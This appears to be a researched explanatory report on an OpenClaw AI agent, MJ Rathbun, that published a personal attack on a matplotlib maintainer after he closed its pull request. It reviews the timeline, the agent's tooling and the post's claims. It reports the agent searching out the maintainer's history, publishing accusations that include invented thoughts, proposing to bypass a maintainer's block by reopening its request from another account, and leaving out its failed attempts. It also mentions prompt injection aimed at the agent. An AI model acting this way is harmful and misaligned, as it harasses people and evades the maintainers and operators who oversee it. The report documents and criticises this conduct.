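# The AI agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer after its pull request was rejected

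## What are the project, the agent and the tools in this case?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then searched the web for material about Shambaugh and published a post attacking his character, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" (hereafter the Gatekeeping post). An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and publish pages as well as write text. Its operator is the person who sets it up, gives it accounts and instructions, and can stop it.

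### Matplotlib and its maintainers

Matplotlib is the usual choice for drawing graphs in Python. Shambaugh put its downloads at about 130 million a month in his own account of the episode, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Many downloads of any such library come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, so the number of people who use Matplotlib is far smaller, but still large.

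The project is open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. Maintainers, who are often volunteers like Shambaugh, review the proposals, and only they can accept or reject them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called this work a "thankless task". Shambaugh wrote that matplotlib, like many other projects, faces a surge of poor contributions made with AI coding tools, more than its maintainers can comfortably review.

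People contribute to matplotlib through GitHub, a website that hosts code and discussion about it. A contributor copies the project to their own account, edits the copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. Automatic tests run on the new code. A maintainer then reviews it, may ask for revisions, and either merges the change into the project or closes the pull request. A closed pull request stays public, and its author can usually keep commenting on it.

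MJ Rathbun described the first half of this process in a post on its own website, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 10 February. The post concerns pull request 31132, which aimed to replace `column_stack`, a function that sets arrays of numbers side by side as the columns of a table, with faster equivalents. The agent wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The automatic tests failed almost at once because the substitutes handle a mixture of one-dimensional and two-dimensional arrays differently. The agent then cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. The next step on its list was to wait for a maintainer's review.

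The pull request answered an "issue", an entry on the project's public list of bugs and wanted improvements. This one described a minor gain in speed, as Willison noted, and carried the label "Good first issue", which marks small, well-documented jobs that a newcomer can do without knowing the insides of the library. Larson (2026) explained in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that maintainers leave these jobs undone on purpose, as a way in for new contributors. An experienced maintainer could often finish such a job in less time than it takes to guide a beginner through it, but the purpose is to bring in beginners, some of whom stay. If an agent completes the job, the project gets the small improvement but loses that opening for a newcomer.

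Matplotlib also has no system for reserving an issue, so a contributor claims one by opening a pull request for it. This works tolerably when people need days to write the code, but less well when software can write it in minutes.

### The rule on AI contributions

Shambaugh summarised matplotlib's policy as a requirement for "a human in the loop for any new code" who could show that they understood the change. Jehudi (2026) reproduces the policy's full wording as of February 2026 in a message of 23 February, replying to Matteo Golin's proposal that NuttX, an open-source operating system for small devices, adopt it word for word. Contributors were not to post the output of language models as comments. Those who used AI as an aid had to understand their changes fully, be able to explain why the approach was right, and add something from their own competence. The maintainers kept the right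 to reject what looked like low-value AI output. It was "strictly forbidden to post AI generated content to issues or PRs" using "automated tooling such as bots or agents", and anyone who did so could be banned or reported to GitHub.

That last prohibition was recent. An early version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* only told people to be wary of posting AI output as comments. A copy stored by November 2025 bans such comments and also requires personal competence, but does not mention bots or agents. The maintainers therefore added the sentence about agents between November and 23 February. It is unclear whether it was in place by 10 February, when MJ Rathbun described its pull request.

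The policy's older wording was enough to justify closing the pull request, though it would be too strong to say that the agent broke an explicit ban on agents. That wording required contributors to understand their changes and be able to explain them, and it dismissed feeding input to an AI and posting the result. If no person was behind MJ Rathbun's code, nobody could meet that requirement. On 12 February, Larson described the policy as clear and the pull request as a breach of it.

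The demand for understanding has a practical reason, which MJ Rathbun's own post illustrates. One of the lessons it lists is to combine two two-dimensional arrays by stacking one on top of the other, then swapping rows and columns. In general this gives the wrong table, because `column_stack` sets the arrays side by side as they are, whereas the recipe also swaps the rows and columns of each. The tests passed, and the mistake in the post does not show that any of the nine replacements was faulty, but it would have misled a reviewer who relied on the author's explanation.

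Matplotlib has since rewritten the rule. In the *Contributing guide* for release 3.11.0, online by June 2026, the section is titled "Use of Generative AI" and has a friendlier opening, with a statement that the tools can be helpful. It allows contributors to use AI to understand existing code, get ideas, and translate or proofread their own words. It bans bots and agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by opening issues and pull requests or by commenting. The pull request form now has a heading for disclosing AI use, and maintainers will close any AI-generated pull request for a good first issue.

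Jehudi thought the paragraph on agents, with its flat ban, was too strict for NuttX. Non-native English speakers might want AI to prepare context for reviewers, and Jehudi saw letting an agent submit the pull request as a natural next step. Jehudi preferred to penalise low-value automated contributions and leave room for good ones. But somebody must read a contribution to judge its value, so this approach would take up core developers' time, which Matplotlib said its policy was meant to save.

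### How an OpenClaw agent works

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act continuously from a user's computer. Willison guessed this from the crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on the agent's GitHub profile, because OpenClaw's emblem is a lobster.

OpenClaw is a program, called the Gateway, that runs in the background and passes messages between a separate language model, a set of tools and the chat applications, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, where the user gives it orders. The user picks the model, so two agents running the same OpenClaw software may behave quite differently. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek among the choices, along with models that run entirely on the user's machine.

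A language model by itself retains nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw makes up for this with plain-text files in a folder on the user's disk, the workspace. The main ones, going by OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the software's documentation, are these:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | the agent's personality, tone and limits |
| AGENTS.md | operating instructions, including how to use memory |
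| USER.md | who the user is and how to address them |
| MEMORY.md | long-term notes worth keeping |
| daily logs | a record of each day's events, one file per day |
| HEARTBEAT.md | a short checklist for scheduled runs |

At the start of each session, the software copies the standing instructions, including SOUL.md, into the system prompt, the text a model receives before any request. OpenClaw's documentation describes this copying as automatic. The January 2026 template, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026), also included an instruction to read SOUL.md, USER.md and the last two days' logs before doing anything else, followed by the words "Don't ask permission. Just do it." In context, those words refer only to reading the files. Under a later edition of the template, the agent relies on the text that the software supplies. Either way, the model receives the description in SOUL.md before it takes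 its first step, and a change to the file carries over into every later session.

Both the user and the agent can edit these files. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several such agents. Its guide, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, compares SOUL.md to a constitution and states that an agent can read, edit and extend any file in its workspace. An agent that writes a lesson into its memory, or a new trait into SOUL.md, changes the instructions it will later follow.

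The model acts through tools. Its output can include a request to read, write or edit a file, or to execute a command. OpenClaw carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool requests. The tool for executing commands matters most because it can do nearly everything a person can do on a computer by typing, such as installing programs, searching code and uploading files. A user can restrict the tools or confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the machine. Another file in the workspace, TOOLS.md, contains only advice on how to use the tools and doesn't control which ones are available.

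An OpenClaw agent can keep working without new messages from its user because a timer starts it regularly. According to UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*, the software starts a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes by default. It sends the model the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, and the model either finds something to do or reports that all is well. Users can also schedule tasks for specific times, and an outside event such as an incoming message can start a run. A person can therefore write "look for open-source issues to fix" once, and the agent can keep doing so while they are away for a week.

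The Northeastern group reports that when its agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail program without anyone telling them how. According to an account on the group's website, written by the agents or their colleagues, one agent, Mira, wrote to everyone in the laboratory before anyone told it to stop. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent software, places OpenClaw's upper limit at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where an agent breaks a complex goal into steps and carries it out from end to end. The fifth level is operation with no human oversight. The rating describes what the design permits, but operators decide how closely to watch the agent and can use the same software while dictating every move.

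Nobody can shut these agents down centrally. Shambaugh pointed out on The Shamblog that the software is already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and that no AI company runs it. A company that supplies the model could refuse service to a customer if it knew which customer was behind an agent, but it can't do this when the model runs on the user's own machine.

### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

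OpenClaw was less than three months old when MJ Rathbun opened its pull request. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It connected WhatsApp to a language model that could operate his computer. After Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, a reference to lobsters molting. It became OpenClaw on 29 January according to Li and colleagues, or 30 January according to Weidener and colleagues.

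Interest in the project surged around the time of its last name change, and by 2 February about 60,000 more GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) it. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to ease of use, since people with no programming experience could install OpenClaw and talk to it through an app they already had. They write that the project still had no steering committee or security response team in those weeks. Steinberger took a job at OpenAI in February, and plans followed for a foundation to look after the software.

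Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a separate project, on 28 January, in the middle of the renaming. It is a social network for AI agents, laid out like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, while humans may only read. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but security researchers at the firm Wiz traced these to only about 17,000 human owners, and it is doubtful how much of the activity was the agents' own. According to Shambaugh, maintainers had mostly dealt with people pasting in AI output, but around the start of February, because of Moltbook and OpenClaw, they began to meet agents that seemed to act entirely by themselves.

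### Publishing without an editor

GitHub hosts websites as well as code. Anyone with an account can create a repository, a folder of files whose history GitHub keeps, and have GitHub publish those files as web pages at an address that begins with the account's name. MJ Rathbun's blog was one of these sites, under the account crabby-rathbun.

An agent can do all of this from the command line. OpenClaw's documentation gives commands for backing up the agent's workspace to GitHub. One logs the computer in, and another creates a repository and uploads the files. The documentation recommends a private repository for backups because the workspace holds the agent's memory, but a blog needs a public one with the web-page service turned on. After that, the agent can publish a post by writing a text file and uploading it, and the page is online shortly afterwards. Nobody at GitHub reads a page before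 it appears, though GitHub may act on a complaint later. The operator may only need to supply the account and the login, which stay on the computer for the agent to use again.

A pull request, by contrast, is merged only if a maintainer approves it. MJ Rathbun could use both its website and pull requests from the start. Larson judged from the website that the agent had been running for about four days when it produced the Gatekeeping post. It had already published an account of the failed tests there on 10 February, while the pull request was still waiting for review.

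## What happened, from the pull request until the agent went silent?

The episode lasted nine or ten days, though the attack took a single night. The table lists the events in order. Several dates are inferences, explained in the text below.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | MJ Rathbun opens pull request 31132 |
| night of 10–11 February | Shambaugh closes it; the agent publishes the Gatekeeping post, links to it in the thread and publishes a second post |
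| probably 11 February | other maintainers reply; the agent publishes an apology |
| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first account |
| 13 February | Shambaugh's second account; the agent's 59 hours of unbroken activity end |
| about 16 February | Shambaugh's third account, with activity data |
| about 17 February | the operator makes an anonymous statement |
| 17–19 February | the agent's GitHub account goes quiet |
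| by 20 February | Shambaugh's fourth account |

### The pull request and its closing

Shambaugh had prepared the task that MJ Rathbun took on. He explained on The Shamblog that he found the possible speed gain, wrote it up as issue 31130, described the solution and ran the benchmarks. This took him longer than making the change himself would have, but he meant the task for a beginner.

The agent opened pull request 31132 on Tuesday, 10 February. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a reference site's copy of the thread, preserves the opening text. The agent presented the cut-down version of its change and cited the benchmarks in the issue to show the benefit. Running time fell 36% in one test, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second), and 24% in the other, from 36.47 to 27.67. The 36% figure that the agent later compared with Shambaugh's own work therefore came from Shambaugh's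 measurement.

Shambaugh closed the request with a brief comment that did not discuss the code. He noted that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and wrote that "this issue is intended for human contributors". According to MIT Technology Review's *Online harassment is entering its AI era* (2026), he then went to bed, woke in the middle of the night, checked his email and found that the agent had answered with a blog post about him.

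Accounts of the timing differ. The best evidence is the GitHub activity data that Shambaugh later published on The Shamblog. It shows the account working without a long break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the Gatekeeping post eight hours in. To fit those times, the run must have begun between roughly 6 p.m. and midnight, so the post appeared between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. on Wednesday 11 February, in whatever time zone Shambaugh used. The agent opened the pull request during the same run, so it published the attack at most eight hours later, and Shambaugh closed the pull request in between.

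*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's second post of that night (hereafter the Two Hours post), gives a shorter interval. In it, the agent wrote that it had gone from submitting the change to a public battle "in the last two hours". If so, Shambaugh closed the request within two hours of its opening. But two hours before the Gatekeeping post would be midnight or later in Shambaugh's time zone, and the thread dates the request to the 10th. The run may have started a little before six, the two dates may come from different time zones, or the agent's figure may be approximate, so the exact time of the closing is uncertain.

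The disagreements about days are easier to sort out. Ars Technica's article *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026), which the site later withdrew over invented quotations, put the pull request on Monday. That is a day too early, according to the thread and NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German technology site heise, dated the closing to Wednesday. This could be correct in German time, since late Tuesday evening in the Americas is already Wednesday in Germany. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry dates the incident to 11 February, the day of the attack.

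### The agent's account of the attack

The Two Hours post is a work log that includes the agent's commands. After its pull request was closed, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile, then searched for every issue and pull request he had opened in matplotlib. It also fetched the details of its own closed request. It counted at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that the project had accepted, and used these to accuse him of hypocrisy.

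The agent then wrote the Gatekeeping post and uploaded it to its website. It saved the post in two folders because it was unsure which of two layouts the site used. It then commented on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by his username and linking to what it called "the takedown". The link was malformed, so the agent deleted the comment and reposted it with a working link. When the computer could not find the GitHub tool by its short name, the agent used the full path. It listed these problems under "Obstacles", in the same tone as the rest.

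Rathbun titled this phase "Counterattack". The lessons it drew from the night included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It also planned to watch whether Shambaugh would respond or "double down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document later incidents in support of "AI contributor rights".

GitHub's public record can confirm the upload and the comment, but the only evidence for the searches is the agent's own account. The post is timestamped midnight on 11 February, but website software often prints midnight when an author supplies a date without a time, so the timestamp doesn't help establish the order of events.

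### What the maintainers answered

Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib maintainer, explained in the thread why the project reserves some issues for new contributors. Shambaugh followed with a much longer comment, addressed to the agent. He endorsed Hoffmann's explanation and added that running speed was only one of the project's goals. He said the maintainers also had to consider trust, communication, the health of the community and the burden of review, and that they wanted to use this issue to bring in new programmers. He wrote that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks before, and that its norms assumed it was.

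He was blunter about the blog post, saying that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed", whether or not a written policy forbade it. He said the agent should first have commented to ask for an explanation. Such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, he said, but he preferred to wait and see how an unprecedented situation developed.

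Shambaugh also thought the agent could have avoided the dispute by first reading the contributing guide, or just the comments on the issue. From either, it would have learned that the project was not accepting AI contributions there and why. He asked AI agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating, and he expected the policy to change as AI became more capable and reliable. Because matplotlib exists to show data to people, and models process images very differently, he expected much of its maintenance to need a person who could look at the result.

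In the comment, Shambaugh offered the agent "grace" and asked for the same in return, but also wrote that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. He said he could not tell whether a person had directed the post. Because the operator was unknown, the thread was the obvious place to reach either the agent or its operator.

The thread had 45 comments by the time Ars Technica covered it. NDTV reported that maintainers locked the thread to further public comments after the dispute went viral. The exact time of the lock is uncertain.

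### The apology

The agent answered the criticism with another post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It began by admitting, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". It now wrote that the maintainers had closed its pull request because their AI policy reserved the issue for new human contributors. As Mossdorf reported, the agent promised to calm the dispute, apologise in the pull request thread and read a project's guidelines more carefully before contributing. It also promised to keep its future responses focused on the work rather than the people.

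This reversed the agent's position in the Two Hours post, where it had blamed the closing of its pull request on ego and insecurity. Mossdorf dated the Truce post to a day after the attack, but the post's web address, visible in Longterm Wiki's copy, contains the date 11 February, as do those of the other two posts. The address is better evidence than a news report, although the agent chose it. The apology falls within the 59 hours on either date.

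The maintainers' replies are the obvious candidate for what prompted the change, but this is less clear. The operator later recalled telling the agent "you should act more professional" when it passed on the negative reactions to its comment. Either message could have been enough to make a language model apologize, and the agent may well have had both in its context.

The agent left the Gatekeeping post online after apologizing, so anyone who followed a link to it or found it through a search still read the accusations. The apology's promise to behave better would outlast the session only if the agent or the operator had written it into one of the agent's files.

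### From the first public account to the operator's statement

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply, hoping to get his version to readers early. He published it on The Shamblog on 12 February at 16:22 UTC. By then the agent had moved on to other work. Rathbun claimed on its website, in *About MJ Rathbun*, to have expertise in five programming languages and in methods such as density functional theory, which is used to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids. It said its aim was to fix bugs and add features in scientific software on GitHub.

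One of the agent's other targets was PySCF, a Python library for quantum chemistry. In a blog post, the agent listed its blocked pull request there as an obstacle and suggested closing the request and opening it again from a different account. This would have bypassed a maintainer's decision, which is hard to reconcile with the Truce post, though it is uncertain which post came first.

The agent also published an essay asking to be "judged by what I create, not by what I am" and complaining that others had told it to be "more professional" when it was only being honest. The operator's statement contains nearly the same words, so the agent may have been responding to that message, but the phrase is common enough that this could be coincidence.

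In his second account, which internal references date to 13 February, Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it. He also said that the maintainers had since discussed the change and decided against it. The speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

A reader commented below the post that a human newcomer would have wasted the same effort, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on technical grounds. The first point has some merit. The second assumes that he had technical grounds at the time, but by his account the maintainers arrived at them only in later discussion.

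The third account appeared early the following week and contained the activity data. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the agent was still trying to submit changes to open-source projects and still blogging. He asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was this one, and suggested they could prove it anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He most wanted the history of the agent's SOUL.md file.

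He also quoted a comment the agent had left on pull request 63 of its own website's repository. The agent wrote that its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and to "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that companies bill for when someone uses a model), but only after the matplotlib incident. It argued that a boss who objects afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. This is an odd conclusion, since objecting late would seem to count against the boss. The agent also named itself as the one who had deployed it. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it.

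Another reason for caution about anything the agent wrote after the story spread is that strangers were trying to disable or steer it. Two readers of The Shamblog noted that people had been filling the agent's repositories with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One of them also saw many attempts at prompt injection, which is text planted so that an agent will treat it as instructions. The agent's behaviour up to the Gatekeeping post is therefore better evidence of what its own setup produced.

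### The operator's statement and the end of the activity

The operator came forward about six days after the attack, by Shambaugh's count, or around 17 February, in an anonymous statement on the agent's website. Its author described the agent as a kind of social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it went up. Publishing on the site required access to the agent's account, which is a fair reason to think the author was the operator, though the agent had the same access.

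Shambaugh replied, asking the operator to stop the agent's activity on GitHub and to say which lines SOUL.md had contained at the start. The agent then published its own post, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which disclosed more of its configuration. Its copy of SOUL.md matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. The title suggests that the agent's context by then included a possible shutdown.

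In his fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported that the agent's GitHub account was no longer active "as of yesterday". His first post, last revised at 03:08 UTC on 20 February, links to the fourth, so the activity stopped no later than the 19th. It cannot have stopped much before the 17th, when the operator's statement appeared.

The account is inactive, which could mean that the operator switched the agent off or only took away its GitHub login. The same software could run again under another name, though there is no sign that it has.

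Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account in place as a public record. The pull request thread and the Truce post were still online on 20 March, when Longterm Wiki stored its copies. The AI Incident Database lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. There may be no single model to identify, because the operator claimed to have switched among models from different companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

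## What did the agent's post claim about the maintainer, and was it true?

In the Gatekeeping post, the agent argued that Shambaugh had rejected good code out of prejudice. It was right that he closed the pull request because an agent had submitted it, and that matplotlib had accepted speed improvements from him. But the agent left out his reasons, relied on a measurement he had made, and attributed thoughts to him that it could not have known.

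| Claim in the Gatekeeping post | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because its author was an AI agent | True, but misleading without his reasons |
| Excluding AI agents was his decision | Misleading: he applied an existing policy |
| The code was correct | Probably true of the final version |
| The code was a valuable 36% improvement | Misleading |
| Shambaugh was a hypocrite because he made speed improvements himself | False, though he did make them |
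| He hid comments by other bots | Unverified |
| He acted from insecurity | Unsupported |

### Why Shambaugh closed the request

In the passage that The Shamblog reproduces, the agent said Shambaugh had closed the pull request because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It said the code was not wrong or bad and had not broken anything. Shambaugh's closing comment confirms that the agent was right about the immediate cause.

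However, the post misleadingly presented the rejection as one man's decision. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Matplotlib* (2025), a newsletter on the project's activity, describes pull request 30761, which clarified the restrictions on generative AI. That was in the week to 24 November 2025, eleven weeks before MJ Rathbun opened its own pull request.

*The Agentic Smack-Down*, an article by Fuqua, an architect of corporate AI systems, points out that the rule generally depended on whether a person took responsibility for the code. The agent reduced this to hostility towards AI. It could not have quoted Hoffmann, who explained the project's reasons in the thread only after the attack, but Shambaugh had already pointed to the discussion in the issue in his closing comment.

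The agent also claimed that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments on the issue, but it is uncertain whether he did. The project's rules already prohibited posting AI output as comments, so hiding such comments would have been ordinary moderation.

### What the code change did

Matplotlib stores its data in arrays from NumPy, a Python library. A one-dimensional array is a list of numbers, and a two-dimensional array is a table. According to its pull request, the agent replaced the function `np.column_stack` with `np.vstack().T` in three places.

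The example in NumPy's documentation uses two lists, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). `column_stack` makes each list a column. `vstack` makes each list a row, and `.T` then swaps rows and columns, which gives the same table:

```
column_stack      vstack         vstack, then .T
   1 4            1 2 3               1 4
   2 5            4 5 6               2 5
   3 6                                3 6
```

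For lists of equal length, the two methods always give the same values. For tables they usually don't. Given two tables of the same shape, `column_stack` places them side by side, while the replacement also swaps each table's rows and columns. The results match only if the swap leaves both tables unchanged. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), `column_stack` gives the rows (1, 2, 5, 6) and (3, 4, 7, 8), but the replacement gives (1, 3, 5, 7) and (2, 4, 6, 8). Python raises no error, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

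Combining a table with a list usually causes an error. This happened in the agent's first attempt, which combined a table of 19 rows and 3 columns with a list of 19 zeros. If the table had been square, the code would have run but swapped the table's rows and columns.

The change is therefore safe only where the code always receives lists. The agent wrote in its description that it had modified only verified safe cases. Fuqua thought the agent had chosen the cases correctly, and the final version passed the automated tests, so the code was probably correct.

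But the agent's work was less careful than the Gatekeeping post implied. On 10 February, Rathbun had called its failed first attempt a "blind replacement" and conceded that it should have tested the code on its own machine before uploading it. The Gatekeeping post was fair in saying that Shambaugh didn't close the request because it broke anything, but it left out the failed attempt and the lack of testing.

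The agent's descriptions of its final version also conflict. Its pull request reported three replacements in three files, but its blog post reported nine in four. In *Comment on AI agent writes blog post to shame a developer*, forum user nimble counted four files in the pull request itself. The agent may have cut the change down again without correcting everything it had written, or it may have miscounted. A reviewer would have needed to resolve the discrepancy before merging.

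### What the 36% measured

The replacement can be faster because of the order in which it writes numbers to memory, which works like one long row of cells. In the example above, `column_stack` alternates between the lists and writes 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, while `vstack` copies each list whole and writes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The `.T` step then changes how NumPy reads the cells without moving any numbers, so the replacement avoids interleaving them.

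In the better of the two benchmarks, the time for one call fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. There are two ways to express this as a percentage:

- reduction in time: (20.63 − 13.18) ÷ 20.63 = 0.361, or 36% less time
- increase in speed: 20.63 ÷ 13.18 − 1 = 0.565, or 57% more speed

In the other benchmark, which included broadcasting (NumPy's expansion of arrays to a common shape), the 24% cut in time is a 32% increase in speed. The pull request called the changes "24% faster" and "36% faster", and nimble objected that these figures were reductions in time. The objection is correct, but the wording understated the gain and so did not help the agent's case.

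More importantly, the numbers came from Shambaugh's issue. nimble noted that the agent had also taken its explanation of the memory layout from there, and the agent included no benchmark of its own in the pull request.

The change also saves little time in absolute terms, at 7.45 microseconds a call, so a program would have to call the function about 134,000 times to save one second. Fuqua's estimate of perhaps 25 microseconds a call is too high, since the whole operation took only 20.63 microseconds in the better benchmark. Maintainers bother with small savings because they can add up in a library that millions of programs use, but a benchmark of one function does not show how much faster a chart will appear.

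### Why the maintainers decided against the change

Shambaugh did not explain on The Shamblog why the maintainers later judged the speedup too fragile and machine-specific. Judging by how the replacement works, they may have meant that the time to copy numbers depends on the processor, the size of the arrays and the version of NumPy, so a gain on one computer may shrink or disappear on another. The new memory layout can also slow later steps that read the table row by row.

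The replacement is also easier to misuse. If a programmer later passes tables to one of the altered lines, it could produce a wrong result with no warning. `column_stack` handles both lists and tables, and its name describes what it does, which makes the code easier to read. In exchange for these drawbacks, the code would have run a few microseconds faster.

The agent was wrong about the value of the change, but it had a reasonable basis for its belief, because Shambaugh's own issue presented the speedup as worthwhile.

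### The charge of hypocrisy

The agent based this charge on Shambaugh's record of at least seven accepted speed improvements, several of them for 3D charts. Shambaugh plainly values speed, and so does the project. Matplotlib (2026) announced in its 3.11.0 release notes that some 3D charts now draw up to ten times faster, though the notes do not credit anyone by name.

Caring about speed would make Shambaugh a hypocrite only if he had broken a rule that he enforced against the agent. The project required a person who understood each change, and he could meet that requirement for his own code. Its maintainers also wanted to leave easy jobs to beginners, and he had done so in the case that the agent complained about, even though that took more time.

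The agent also compared its own 36% gain with a 25% gain from one of Shambaugh's accepted pull requests, which it cited as number 31059. It is unclear what the 25% measured, or whether number 31059 is the change the agent described. Even if the citation is correct, nobody can tell which improvement is larger without knowing how much of a chart's drawing time each step takes. For example, a 25% cut in a step that takes half of the drawing time saves 12.5% of the total, while a 36% cut in a step that takes 1% of it saves 0.36%.

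Shambaugh had also measured the 36%, so the agent was in effect comparing one of his own results with another. He had never objected that the agent's improvement was too small, so a bigger percentage would not have addressed his reason for closing the pull request.

### The charge of insecurity

The agent claimed that its pull request had made Shambaugh feel threatened. It invented thoughts for him, including "If an AI can do this, what's my value?", and accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom". It first presented this as what it thought had happened, but a few lines later called it "insecurity, plain and simple". The evidence it had gathered was a short comment closing the pull request and a list of his contributions, neither of which shows how he felt.

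The imagined thought also makes little sense, because Shambaugh had done the harder part of the work himself. He considered the remaining job suitable for a beginner, so an agent's ability to complete it was hardly a reason for an experienced maintainer to doubt his own value. His measured reply in the thread does not prove that he felt no unease, since people can write calmly about things that worry them. The charge is unsupported, but nobody other than Shambaugh could show that it is false.

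Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the agent had "presented hallucinated details as truth", meaning details the language model had made up. He did not list them, but the invented thoughts are an obvious candidate. He also wrote that the agent had searched the wider internet for his personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this". Such praise can make an attack seem fair-minded, but it didn't support the accusation.

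### Should maintainers judge the code or the contributor?

The agent's best argument, which does not depend on anything about Shambaugh, was that a project should judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Three lines of Python run the same way whoever wrote them, and users get the same benefit. Maintainers already use tests and reviews to catch bad code, and they accept work from strangers whose qualifications they cannot check. If they reject code because of its author, they may lose good work and leave users worse off.

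For this issue, the maintainers have a convincing reply, which is that they cared more about having a newcomer write the code than about getting it written. Neither an agent nor an experienced programmer could meet that goal, however good their work. Fuqua compares the agent to a robot that comes to a volunteer orientation and eats all the sandwiches.

The project had little reason to expect that teaching Rathbun would produce a long-term contributor, though the agent was arguably a newcomer too. Rathbun had planned to look for more beginners' tasks "to build experience with open-source workflows", and OpenClaw's memory files let an agent keep notes between sessions, so Shambaugh's description of such agents as "ephemeral" on The Shamblog is a little too strong. But the notes are stored on the operator's computer, where the operator can delete them at any time, and one lesson Rathbun recorded,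 its rule for combining tables, was wrong.

The teaching argument does not apply to ordinary issues, where the project just wants a fix. For those, the main reason to restrict agents is the effort of reviewing their code. Fuqua quotes Hoffmann as writing in the thread that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". Agents can produce any number of pull requests with little effort, but a small group of core developers still has to read them. A rule based on the author will exclude some good code, but maintainers can apply it without reading the code. This argument would weaken if checking an agent's work took much less effort.

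Fuqua also argues that contributing is a relationship, because somebody has to answer questions about the code and repair it later. This is a weaker reason for rejecting this change, because many people contribute once and never return, and a three-line substitution needs little upkeep.

John, the Shamblog reader who would have preferred a technical rejection, also thought the project contradicted itself by reserving the task for beginners and then saying it would not have merged the code anyway. Another commenter, Iori, replied that a submission can fail for both reasons, and that a human would at least learn from the technical feedback. Iori is right that the two reasons are compatible. But the task did risk wasting a beginner's effort, and the project could have avoided that by testing the speedup on several computers before advertising the task.

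Rejecting the pull request on technical grounds would have made it harder for the agent to allege prejudice, but Shambaugh had no technical objection yet. The agent could also have sent a revised version within minutes, giving the maintainers more to review. It would have been better to explain the real reason at greater length, as Hoffmann did afterwards. That might have made the agent's accusation less persuasive to readers, but the policy won't save maintainers any time if they have to write a long explanation for every automated request.

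## Who believed the post, and what harm did it do?

On 13 February, two days after the Gatekeeping post appeared, Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. His count was informal, and he was the person the post attacked. He didn't say how many comments he had read or on which sites, and people who comment are a small and unusual fraction of readers. Nobody seems to have published a better count.

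He also noticed that commenters generally sided with the agent where someone had linked directly to its blog, rather than where people had read his account or the full GitHub thread. He attributed this to the post's emotional force and to the "bullshit asymmetry principle", which says that checking a false claim takes far more work than making one. His explanation is plausible, but the pattern may also partly reflect what readers already believed. Someone who already thought that projects should ignore who wrote the code would be more likely to link to the agent's version, and to do so among people who agreed.

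Some of those who sided with the agent may not have believed what it wrote about Shambaugh. One commenter in the GitHub thread argued that users gain more from a better library than from one that reserves easy jobs for people. Someone could hold that view and still think the agent's claim that Shambaugh was insecure was nonsense. So probably fewer than a quarter of commenters accepted the personal accusations.

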